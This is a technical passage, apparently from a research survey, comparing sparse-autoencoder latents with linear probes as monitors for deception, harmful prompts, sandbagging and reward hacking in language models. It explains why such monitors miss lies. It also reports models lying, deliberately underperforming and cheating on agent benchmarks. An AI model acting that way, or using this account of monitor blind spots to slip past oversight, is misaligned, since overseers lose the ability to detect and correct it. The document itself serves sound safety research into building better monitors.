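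*SynthSAEBench* also reports two measures of how well latents match the ground-truth features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and features when they are paired one to one to maximize the total. Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents match only 3,000 different features, uniqueness is 0.73, which indicates that some latents split or duplicate features but doesn't distinguish between the two.

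MCC can rise while detection gets worse. In Chanin's audit, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose in four of the five designs, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. The latents' directions matched the true directions as well as before or better, but the latents fired too often. Someone who chose among these SAEs by MCC could easily pick one that raises more false alarms.

Reconstruction error is an even worse guide to whether an SAE has recovered the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on data with 256 known features. The reconstruction error was close to the lowest possible, but only 44 runs recovered even one feature with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The SAEs used about ten times as many latents per input as there were features present. In one setting, doubling the latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of features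 recovered from 0.1% to 3.6%, the largest improvement from any change.

These tests provide stronger evidence against a training method than for one. An SAE that misses a fifth of the cases of a simple artificial feature is unlikely to do better on deception, but a perfect score would not show whether real deception behaves like the artificial features.

### Which metric detects which failure

The table covers five failures: splits, duplicates (extra latents for the same thing), gaps, mixed latents and missing concepts (those with no latent).

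| Metric | Split | Duplicate | Gap | Mixed latent | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Partly, if the parts have similar directions | Yes | No | Partly, as a higher average | No |
| Co-activation, Jaccard or causal similarity in one dictionary | No, if the parts never fire together | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transport plan between two dictionaries | If only one has it | If only one has it | If only one has it | If only one has it | If only one lacks it |
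| k-sparse probe | Yes, if the added latent helps enough | No | Partly, as a lower score | No | Yes, as a low score |
| Absorption score | May count it as a gap | No | Yes, if a probe detects the case and another latent carries it | No | No |
| Reconstruction error | No | No | No | No | Barely, if the concept is rare |
| Recall for each labelled subtype | Yes, as misses | No | Yes | No | Yes, as misses |
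| False alarms on matched pairs | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the last two rows measure errors that a monitor would make. They don't identify the cause of those errors, but the other metrics help find it. If recall on phishing emails is low, a k-sparse probe can show whether adding latents fixes it, and the absorption score can show whether a more specific latent carries the missing part.

### Overlap and recall

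Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if any of three latents fires. The latents never fire on honest replies and always fire at the same strength.

| Deceptive replies that the latents catch | Co-activation | Jaccard | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches a separate 10% | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Each catches a separate third | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All catch the same 30% | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Each catches 90%, with independent misses | 0.90 | 0.82 | 99.9% |

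The amount of overlap between a dictionary's latents does not determine its recall, the share of lies it catches. Recall can be 30% or 100% when the latents don't overlap, and 30% or 99.9% when many of them are near-duplicates.

Overlap becomes informative once the builder knows the recall of each latent. If two latents each have recall r, and J is their Jaccard overlap on deceptive replies, the recall of the pair is

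2r / (1 + J)

With r = 40%, the pair catches 80% of deceptive replies if J is 0 and only 40% if J is 1. The same formula works for false alarms on harmless conversations. The ideal partner for a latent therefore overlaps with it little on deceptive replies and heavily on harmless ones. Because nearly all text is harmless, an overlap computed on all text would mostly reflect overlap in false alarms.

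None of these studies relates overlap between latents to the miss rate of a monitor for deception or harm. The closest evidence is in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), which uses a toy model with 22 well-represented features. Researchers commonly count a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, all 22 features passed this test, but for 17 of them the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. A monitor on any of those latents would have had a recall of zero. In a well-trained SAE, the matching latent never fired on its feature for 2 of the 22, at least one of them with a cosine very close to 1.

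Bal found two causes. The first is that some latents in the poorly trained SAE kept losing the TopK selection to others. The second, which also affects good SAEs, is that the toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, so a latent for one feature has a cosine of −1 with the other. A metric that ignores the sign counts this as a perfect match, although the latent can't fire for the second feature. Keeping the sign would expose these cases.

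On a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, only 7 of 83 concepts passed the cosine test, and the matching latent for one of the seven never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. More worryingly, a handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so the latent nearest to a deception direction may not detect deception specifically.

Existing methods could test the link for real monitors. A team could use the same procedure to build a deception monitor on each of 20 dictionaries, set every monitor to the same false alarm rate, and compare each dictionary's overlap scores with its monitor's recall on each labelled kind of lie. With 20 dictionaries, a rank correlation would have to be above about 0.45 or below about −0.45 to be distinguishable from chance.

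## Comparing latents with trained probes on deception, harm and cheating

Someone building a monitor doesn't need a dictionary of latents if they have labelled cases, because they can use those cases to train a linear probe on the raw activations. The probe has no latents, so splitting and absorption can't affect it. Comparing the two kinds of monitor shows whether these defects reduce detection in practice. If latents catch as many lies as the probe, the builder can tolerate their gaps. Splitting and absorption are two of several possible reasons latents might catch fewer.

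### Setting up the comparison

Five detectors are worth comparing, all reading the same layer:

| Detector | What it reads | What the builder fits |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | One latent's activation | A threshold |
| A few latents | k latents' activations | k weights and a threshold |
| All latents | The whole dictionary | One weight per latent |
| Reconstruction | The rebuilt activation x̂ | One weight per number in x̂ |
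| Raw activation | The activation x | One weight per number in x |

Nobody would deploy the reconstruction probe, but it helps to locate a loss. Its score is

w · x̂ + b = (w · c + b) + Σᵢ (w · dᵢ) fᵢ(x)

The reconstruction probe's score is a weighted sum of the latents' activations, so some probe on all the latents gives exactly the same scores. If the all-latents probe does worse than the reconstruction probe, training failed to find those weights, which can easily happen with 100,000 latents and a few thousand examples. If the raw probe and the reconstruction probe have the same weights w, their scores differ by w · (x − x̂), where x is the raw activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the raw probe is clearly better, it is probably using a part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

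Latents may also have an advantage. ReLU makes each latent a nonlinear function of the activation, so a probe on latents can draw boundaries that a linear probe on raw activations can't.

A fair test uses the same tokens, labelled examples and tuning effort for all five detectors, and sets each detector's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on the same harmless conversations. Published comparisons often don't meet this standard, and most report AUROC or F1 rather than recall at a fixed false alarm rate.

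### Ordinary concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expected latents to help most when labelled data are poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit chance patterns in the training set. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. Their latent probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

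To avoid favouring latents by trying many latent probes and reporting the best test score, the team simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data and only then looks at the test data. They measured whether adding latent probes to the practitioner's options improved the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose a latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Latent probes brought no meaningful improvement with fewer examples or unbalanced classes either. When the team flipped up to half of the training labels, a probe on 128 latents did no better than plain logistic regression on raw activations.

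Logistic regression also did better on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text. One task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. It never fired on the French phrase.

To test whether irrelevant latents caused such failures, the team had a language model rank eight latents by relevance on three of these tasks. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change of text, so the failures came mostly from relevant latents that did not work on new text.

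One objection in the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* is that the study used the same layer for every task. A concept might need only a few latents at some other layer, and using the wrong layer hurts a probe limited to a few latents more than one without that limit. The objection has some merit, since Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the raw probes did best there.

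### Harmful requests in unfamiliar data

In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared detectors of harmful intent in user prompts, a concept closer to what a safety monitor needs. A prompt kept its "harmful" label even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it. The work was part of the reason their team moved away from SAE research.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, some in jailbreak wrappers and some with an instruction that made a harmful text harmless, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different wrappers and different harmless instructions. The results on Gemma 2 9B were:

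- A raw linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data.
- A single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap to the raw probe.
- Between 5 and 20 latents were enough for near-perfect scores on familiar data, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data.
- A probe on the reconstruction scored 0.002 below the raw probe on familiar test data and 0.048 below it on unfamiliar data.

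If the 0.048 is a loss of AUROC, even a loss this small could mean that the probe can no longer tell 9.6% of harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.096 × 0.5 = 0.048). It could equally mean that all the scores have become slightly noisier. We would need recall for each subtype of harmful prompt to tell which happened.

The latents did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the comparison, one of the best detectors was a latent for question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the raw probe's score depends partly on what they learned from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw using latents, but then found it again by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a raw probe.

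### Lies

On lies, the two approaches are much closer, partly because both do badly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared them on Gemma 2 27B, using the same layer and the same 1,000 training examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The latent probes could use all 131,072 latents. These are the AUROCs of logistic regression on four tests, with a ceiling for each:

| Test | Raw | Latents | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, latents |
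|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half. This probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its reply was deceptive, so it isn't a strict upper limit for the other probes. Even so, the ceiling is almost the same for raw activations and latents, and both ordinary probes fall far below it. The main problem is that the probes don't generalize from one set of lies to another. On denials of hazardous knowledge, they tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

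The paper names its harm-pressure setting, which consists of two tests about hazardous knowledge, as the main exception to its finding that latents don't help, but the exception is slight. Using latents instead of raw activations raised AUROC by 0.01 for two of the five types of probe on the wrong answers, and lowered it for all five on the denials. One probe, which takes account of pairs of inputs, caught 36% of the denials with latents and 20% with raw activations. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, and it used the default threshold of 0.5 with no limit on false alarms, so it probably just flagged more replies, whether or not they were denials.

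Raw probes looked far better in another study. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at a false alarm rate of 1% on unrelated chat. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. They also tried SAE latents, which worked less well, according to their post *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*.

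That ranking depends on what counts as a harmless case. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the raw logistic probe was the best method for telling deceptive responses from unrelated text, but the methods performed similarly at telling deceptive responses from honest ones. They suspect that their probe partly detects text related to deception. So the raw probe may have done better mostly at recognising the topic, which is the easier task.

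The high scores also do not carry over reliably to smaller models. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* applies the same method to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It trains each probe on one of three deception datasets and tests it on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on other datasets.

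Activations can still contain the relevant information despite a failure like this. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a raw probe on lies told in role-play. It had an AUROC of 0.606 when tested on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using only these components.

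Yoo and Skapars also showed that role-play lies could teach a probe to detect sandbagging. They used a search with labelled sandbagging examples to pick about 14 of the 100 components, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-play, and this probe reached 0.832. The ordinary probe had evidently put its weight on directions that were useful only for role-play. They also had a language model choose components without any sandbagging labels, by reading each component's extreme examples and judging which components were likely to carry over. This raised the sandbagging score only to 0.662, but it raised the score on an insider-trading test from 0.706 to 0.881.

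The evidence from DeLeeuw and colleagues is harder to place in this comparison. They found that most latents with deception labels didn't fire during lies. They also tried to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from lying by adjusting more than 100 latents related to deception. Turning these down as far as possible didn't stop the lies, though the same method did suppress mentions of bananas. Splitting could explain this, because if many latents contribute to deception, turning down one would leave the others active, but misleading labels could explain it too.

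The insider-trading experiment, which used 149 prompts, also included an analysis of all the latents together, without their labels. Responses that made the trade formed visibly different clusters from refusals, which suggests that the latents contained useful information that their labels didn't capture. But a cluster plot doesn't measure how accurately the latents detect deception, and a response can make an illegal trade without lying about it. The experiment also had no raw probe for comparison.

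### Where latents have done better

The clearest success for latents is a filter that detects personal data in messages users send to Rakuten's AI agents, described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). For privacy reasons, the team could train it only on artificial messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. The filter runs a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, over each message and classifies every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

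Probes on latents lost much less recall than probes on raw activations when moved from artificial to real messages. They also outperformed attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and Rakuten deployed them. The result is fairly strong because the team chose the best of several classifiers for each kind of input and tested them on real traffic. However, a smaller language model trained for the task matched the latent probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of the tokens was enough. On English text alone, probes on raw activations did better than latent probes on data like the training set.

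Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones, including a bigger change between training and use, the Japanese text and the token-by-token task. It also suggests that its dictionary had less splitting because it had only eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Goodfire didn't test this explanation separately. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width mattered little for their probes, which is some evidence against it, though they measured this without a change in the text.

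Latents may also outperform probes in some comparisons because they are read over more tokens. Suppose a 200-token prompt has an insult at token 40. A monitor that takes each latent's highest activation over the whole prompt will detect it, while a raw probe at the last token depends on the model having carried the information forward. In a 2024 note that they asked readers to treat as preliminary, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic found that latents had a slight advantage over raw activations as classifiers on one dataset about biological misuse. They took the highest value over all tokens for both, which suits latents better because the individual numbers in a raw activation rarely have a meaning of their own.

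Kantamneni and colleagues used 60 datasets to measure how much the choice of tokens matters. Latent probes that read only the last token beat the probe on raw activations on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over all tokens raised that share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation baseline could also use a probe that learns which tokens to read.

The same problem affects *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They tested latents on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in five languages. For each latent, they summed its activations over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on all these values had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90 on toxicity. A probe on raw activations had an F1 of 0.80 to 0.85, but it used only the last token.

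When they used only the latents that differed most between the classes, F1 fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. But the smaller sets did better than the full set, and varied less, when results were averaged over tests in which the training and test languages could differ. The latents left out may therefore help on familiar text but hurt on unfamiliar text.

### Smaller monitors, not better ones

Latents can also make a monitor smaller. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes monitors that assign one of seven business topics to each token as a model writes. Each monitor reads ten layers of Gemma 3 at once, using either 150 latents per layer or the full raw activations. These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model, with latents chosen for how well they separate the topics. The second size given for latents includes the 3.84 million SAE parameters needed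 to compute them.

| Detector type | F1, latents | F1, raw | Size, latents | Size with encoder | Size, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 2.1M | 5.9M | 20.7M |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 3.6M | 7.4M | 9.7M |
| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.4M | 5.2M | 7.6M |

The raw detectors are about three to ten times larger than the latent detectors because they take in 25,600 numbers per token instead of 1,500. Including the encoder reduces the ratio to 1.3–3.5. Compressing the raw activations to 1,500 principal components would show whether a small monitor needs latents or whether any good summary of the activations would do.

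Which latents the detector used mattered more than whether it used latents or raw activations. When Mallagundla and Patel selected the 150 latents per layer with the highest total activation, the recurrent detector's F1 fell from 96.4% to 87.4%. On the model's own responses, the share of tokens that this detector assigned to a requested topic fell from 95% to 69%. Selecting latents by total activation can therefore produce a much worse monitor from the same dictionary.

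Topics are also an easy case, since a dictionary trained on web text should have many latents for them. Mallagundla and Patel cite a September 2026 guide in which Goodfire advises against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue in a 2026 position paper that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. By that standard, a monitor for a defined kind of lie should normally start from a raw probe.

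### A monitor for cheating without a dictionary

Goodfire built its September 2026 reward-hacking monitor that way, although the company had used latents at Rakuten. The team took simple artificial examples of code and computed one direction:

w = (average activation when cheating) − (average activation when not cheating)

Anything that both groups share cancels out. The team then checked what the direction represents by finding the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in actual use, and another describes an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These texts weren't used to define the direction, so they are some evidence that it represents cheating rather than a quirk of the code. But they only describe cheating, so they can't show how reliably the direction responds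 when a model cheats.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cheating that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable. Its choice of probes over latents wasn't based on a published head-to-head comparison, so its work shows only that a monitor can be built without a dictionary of latents.

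Cheating is also far more common than the deception discussed so far. In three open models on three benchmarks for agents, Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If half of the runs contain cheating, 94% of its alarms are correct, but at the earlier example's rate of one deceptive conversation in 10,000, only 0.16% are correct. A probe that works well for cheating during training could therefore be useless as an alarm for rare lies.

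### Does a lower score point to splitting or absorption?

A lower score alone says very little about its cause, because a missed lie lowers AUROC by the same amount whatever kept the latent silent. To find the reason, the builder has to examine the missed lies themselves:

| Why the latent is silent | Reconstruction probe on the missed lies | Other latents on the missed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Catches them | One or more fire there and mean "deceptive" |
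| Absorption | Catches them | One fires that mainly means something narrower, such as "phishing" |
| Missing concept | Misses them, though a raw probe catches them | None separates them from honest replies |
| Wrong labels in the data | May miss them, as may a raw probe | None helps, and a second labeller calls the replies honest |

The DeepMind results allow part of this diagnosis. On the training data, the best single latent did much worse than the raw probe, but the reconstruction probe was within 0.001 of the raw probe. So the dictionary as a whole had the information needed to detect harmful intent, and no single latent contained all of it. Reconstruction error can't explain why the best latent did so much worse, but either splitting or absorption could.

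A third possibility is that the model has no single feature for harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the concept might not be a simple combination of a few basic ones. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no latent for it, and a raw probe would succeed by adding up many small clues. The best single latent improved greatly when the SAE was trained further on chat data, which suggests that the original dictionary lacked suitable latents.

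Reconstruction error does seem to matter on unfamiliar data, where the reconstruction probe lost up to 0.048. No choice of weights on the latents can recover information that the latents don't contain. But the team also lists another possible cause, that sparse probes may lose accuracy because the dictionary represents misleading clues as clearly as real ones, and suspects that several causes contribute.

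If absorption were the main problem, SAE designs that reduce it should make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that newer ones did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence against absorption as the main cause, because the scores varied a lot and Matryoshka SAEs still have absorption. A more direct test would compare recall across dictionaries with the same width, L0 and reconstruction error but different absorption rates on the target concept.

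The gap in the "living room" latent is clear, but its cause is ambiguous. The French phrase might have its own latent, which would be splitting by language, or the dictionary might have no latent for it. The "living room" latent might also represent the English words rather than the room, in which case it works correctly and the task tested for a different concept. Training a probe on a few latents, using French examples, would distinguish the first case from the second.

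Wrong labels can make the better detector look worse. For one task, Kantamneni and colleagues used a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single latent for ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the raw probe. A probe trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the mistakes, whereas the latent was learned without labels. Deception labels are probably at least as unreliable, so anyone building a monitor should have someone recheck the cases where the latent and the probe disagree.

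A builder can combine these tests in one experiment:

1. Collect fresh lies of known subtypes, including some from settings that the training data don't cover, and honest replies to match.
2. Train the five detectors on the same examples and tokens. Let each use the layer that suits it best on validation data.
3. Set every threshold to the same false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and list the lies that only the raw probe catches and those that only the latents catch.
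4. Recheck the labels of both lists, then sort the raw probe's extra catches with the table above.
5. Retrain the raw probe and the all-latents probe on some of the unfamiliar lies. If both improve sharply on the rest, the original training data were at fault rather than the dictionary.

Suppose a test set contains 300 lies, and the raw probe catches 30 that the latents miss, while the latents catch 10 that the raw probe misses. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and 30 lies are few enough to read one by one. If 25 of them are phishing emails on which a phishing latent fires, absorption is the likely cause. If the 30 have nothing in common and the reconstruction probe misses them too, adding latents from the same dictionary won't help.

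## Repairing or replacing a monitor with gaps

When tests show that a monitor misses one kind of lie, the easiest repair is to keep the dictionary and change what the monitor reads from it. Training a different dictionary takes more work, because the builder has to find new latents and repeat every test. The builder can also drop the SAE and monitor the model's neurons or a written translation of its activations.

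### Reading more of the same dictionary

The quickest repair is to add the missing latents to the family. This suits a feature that has split, but a latent that has absorbed the feature may cause false alarms if it has its own threshold. A small probe on the family's latents can avoid some of these false alarms because it applies one threshold to a weighted sum of their activations.

In the toy model of absorption, the general deception latent fires at 1 on ordinary deception. On phishing emails it is silent, and a merged latent fires at 1.41 instead. The merged latent's decoder direction has a component of 0.71 along the deception direction, so the builder can use the score

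general latent + 0.71 × merged latent

This sum equals 1 in both cases, so a single threshold detects both. The threshold also works for partial absorption, where each latent supplies part of the deception direction and the parts still add up to about 1.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested how much information a few latents leave out. They picked latents that detect a family, such as weekdays, and trained a classifier on them to identify the member, such as Monday. In a BatchTopK dictionary for GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose from 68.9% with up to six latents to 86.7% with up to 24. In a narrower and much sparser TopK dictionary, accuracy stayed at 51.6%, probably because few additional latents met the requirement of firing on at least half of the family's examples. A builder who sets such a rule could exclude latents that would fill a gap in the monitor.

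The main drawback of this repair is that it needs labelled data, since a probe gives the phishing latent a useful weight only if its training examples include phishing. Google DeepMind's latent probes for harmful intent had a similar weakness on unfamiliar prompts. Anyone with enough labels for this repair can also train a probe on the raw activations, which is simpler and usually at least as accurate.

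### Tying the encoder to the decoder

If no combination of existing latents works, the builder can train another dictionary. The smallest change to training is to tie the weights, so that each latent uses the same vector in its encoder and its decoder.

Absorption relies on a difference between a latent's encoder and decoder weights. In the toy model, the general latent has decoder direction g but doesn't activate on phishing because its encoder weights are g − s. If the encoder weights must also be g, their dot product is 1 with both g and g + s. Any threshold that stops the latent from activating on phishing then stops it from activating on all deception.

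Tying the weights removed absorption in the toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. In a harder version, ten features shared nine dimensions, so their directions overlapped. The tied SAE still recovered every direction, but it no longer reconstructed the activations perfectly, because its encoder can't tilt away from neighbouring directions to reduce interference as an untied encoder can. A real layer holds far more than ten features, so the reconstruction error there could be larger or smaller.

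Tied weights don't prevent hedging. In the earlier example, the single latent that mixed concealment with deception already used the same vector for encoding and decoding. A builder who ties the weights therefore still needs the matched pairs that separate deception from the features that occur with it.

### Nesting small dictionaries inside a large one

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, protect general latents in another way. As Martin-Linares and Ling explain, the latents have a fixed order, and training measures the reconstruction several times: with the first m₁ latents only, then with the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The reconstruction loss is the sum

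‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ is the copy from the smallest dictionary and x̂ₙ the copy from the largest.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general deception latent. If that latent does not fire on a phishing email, g + s, the dictionary's reconstruction is zero and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires at 1, the squared error is only 1. Absorption would reduce the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 but add 1 to the reconstruction loss, so it lowers the total loss only if λ, the weight on sparsity, is above about 1.7.

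This protection covers only latents in the smaller dictionaries. A latent for a rare kind of lie would probably appear only in the largest dictionary, where more specific latents could still absorb parts of it.

Small dictionaries also have the worst hedging. In the earlier example, a single latent for concealment picked up some deception, giving 0.97c + 0.23d. Suppose that this latent is the smallest dictionary, and a second latent at right angles to it completes the full one. If both reconstructions count equally, the total error is lowest when the first latent is about 0.99c + 0.12d, which has roughly half as much deception mixed in.

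The measured gains from Matryoshka SAEs depend on the model. Martin-Linares and Ling cite SAEBench's results on Gemma-2-2B, where Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other designs and competitive reconstruction. On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi found that Matryoshka SAEs had more absorption than TopK SAEs for first-letter features. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 60, mean absorption was 17.9% for Matryoshka and 11.6% for TopK. At an L0 of 240, the figures were 52.1% and 23.1%. Someone building a monitor can't assume that a Matryoshka SAE will help on a new model and has to measure gaps for the target concept itself.

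Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make Matryoshka latents more consistent by training in cycles. After each cycle, they scored the latents in the smallest dictionary by their effect on the model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze its encoder directions and retrained everything else. After seven cycles, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections, and dictionaries built around them scored better on several SAEBench metrics.

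This selection would almost certainly discard a latent for rare lies. Each latent's score is the 99th percentile of its effect over all sampled tokens, so a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of those tokens scores zero. The method is useful for summarizing what a model usually does.

### Firing directions in groups

An SAE can split a concept because the model represents it with several dimensions, as it does the days of the week. Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle and only one latent can fire at a time. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it within 5% takes 63. If two latents can fire together, four are enough to reproduce every point exactly.

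Dalili and Mahdavi generalise this. If a concept spans d dimensions and at most k latents may fire for it, with k below d, the number of latents needed for an error of ε grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Their subspace-aware SAE avoids the problem by using a group of decoder directions as its basic unit. For GPT-2 Small, it had 4,096 groups of six directions each. For each token, the encoder computes six numbers per group, keeps the 20 groups whose numbers are largest overall, and sets the rest to zero. A penalty also discourages each group from using more dimensions than necessary.

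They compared the designs at equal widths and L0 values. The next table gives the reconstruction score and the mean absorption for the ten concept families, such as months and colours. The reconstruction score is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the copies as from the original activations, and 0% if it predicts as badly as it does with the activations set to zero. All dictionaries have 12,288 decoder directions.

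| L0 | Absorption, TopK | Absorption, Matryoshka | Absorption, subspace-aware | Reconstruction, TopK and Matryoshka | Reconstruction, subspace-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46.8% | 26.5% | 7.9% | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| 60 | 43.4% | 45.9% | 5.5% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| 120 | 49.7% | 51.0% | 25.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 240 | 59.1% | 73.2% | 36.6% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The subspace-aware design had by far the least absorption at a low L0, but its reconstruction was also worst there. In dictionaries four times as wide, it no longer had an advantage over TopK at an L0 of 240 (58.1% against 58.6%).

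Part of the subspace-aware SAE's improvement comes from counting a whole group as one unit while scoring the other designs latent by latent. When the team scored every design by single directions on first letters, the subspace-aware SAE was no longer consistently the best. The best group size also depends on the concept. At an L0 of 30, groups of two had about half the first-letter absorption of groups of six but more than twice the family absorption. Nobody knows how many dimensions deception has, so someone building a monitor would have to try several sizes.

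Grouping can reduce a monitor's gaps but introduce overlap. One group in the GPT-2 dictionary, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons. The natural signal for an alarm is the group's overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared values. If a group contained both deception and fiction, a lie with values (3, 0) and a story with values (0, 3) would raise the same alarm. The builder could use the separate values to tell them apart, but would need labelled examples to learn how. Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison doesn't cover hedging, which could produce this kind of mixture. The design also keeps a fixed number of groups per token, so added detail in a sentence can still push the right group below the cutoff.

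### Pooling several training runs

To make a dictionary less dependent on its random start, Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from several SAEs. They dropped any latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already kept. From those left, they took the 16,384 that reappeared most often across runs, built a new SAE from them and trained it briefly.

The result had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. Accuracy with the best single latent on SAEBench's probing tasks rose slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673, and the score for automatic labels rose from 0.818 to 0.850. The scores for removing concepts, which are noisy, fell slightly. A modest number of source SAEs was enough, but each used a billion tokens of training data, so the method multiplies the training needed to produce a dictionary. The brief final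 training made some latents less stable again.

Gerasimov and colleagues' benchmark comparison doesn't include absorption, and the method could make gaps worse. In the earlier example, two deception latents had the same decoder direction, but one didn't activate on phishing and the other didn't activate on Ponzi schemes. The method would keep only one of them, although a monitor that read both would have had no gap on either subject. Choosing the most stable latents also tends to exclude rare ones, including any for unusual lies.

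A builder who has already trained several SAEs may do better to keep them all. If two monitors each miss 20% of lies, and their misses are independent, using both leaves 4% undetected. The benefit disappears if all the SAEs have the same gap, and running more of them takes more compute and raises more false alarms.

### Reading the model's own neurons

All these designs assume that the model's neurons are too tangled to read directly. Cammarata, of Goodfire, challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

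Earlier results were less encouraging. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. The percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

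Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. They used this to build a method for tracing circuits, the paths through which parts of a model produce its output.

Neurons have practical advantages for a monitor. The builder doesn't have to train a dictionary, and there is no reconstruction error. A given model has only one set of neurons, so seed stability is not a concern until the model changes. Neurons also lack the usual cause of absorption, because nobody trained them to reconstruct an activation from as few units as possible.

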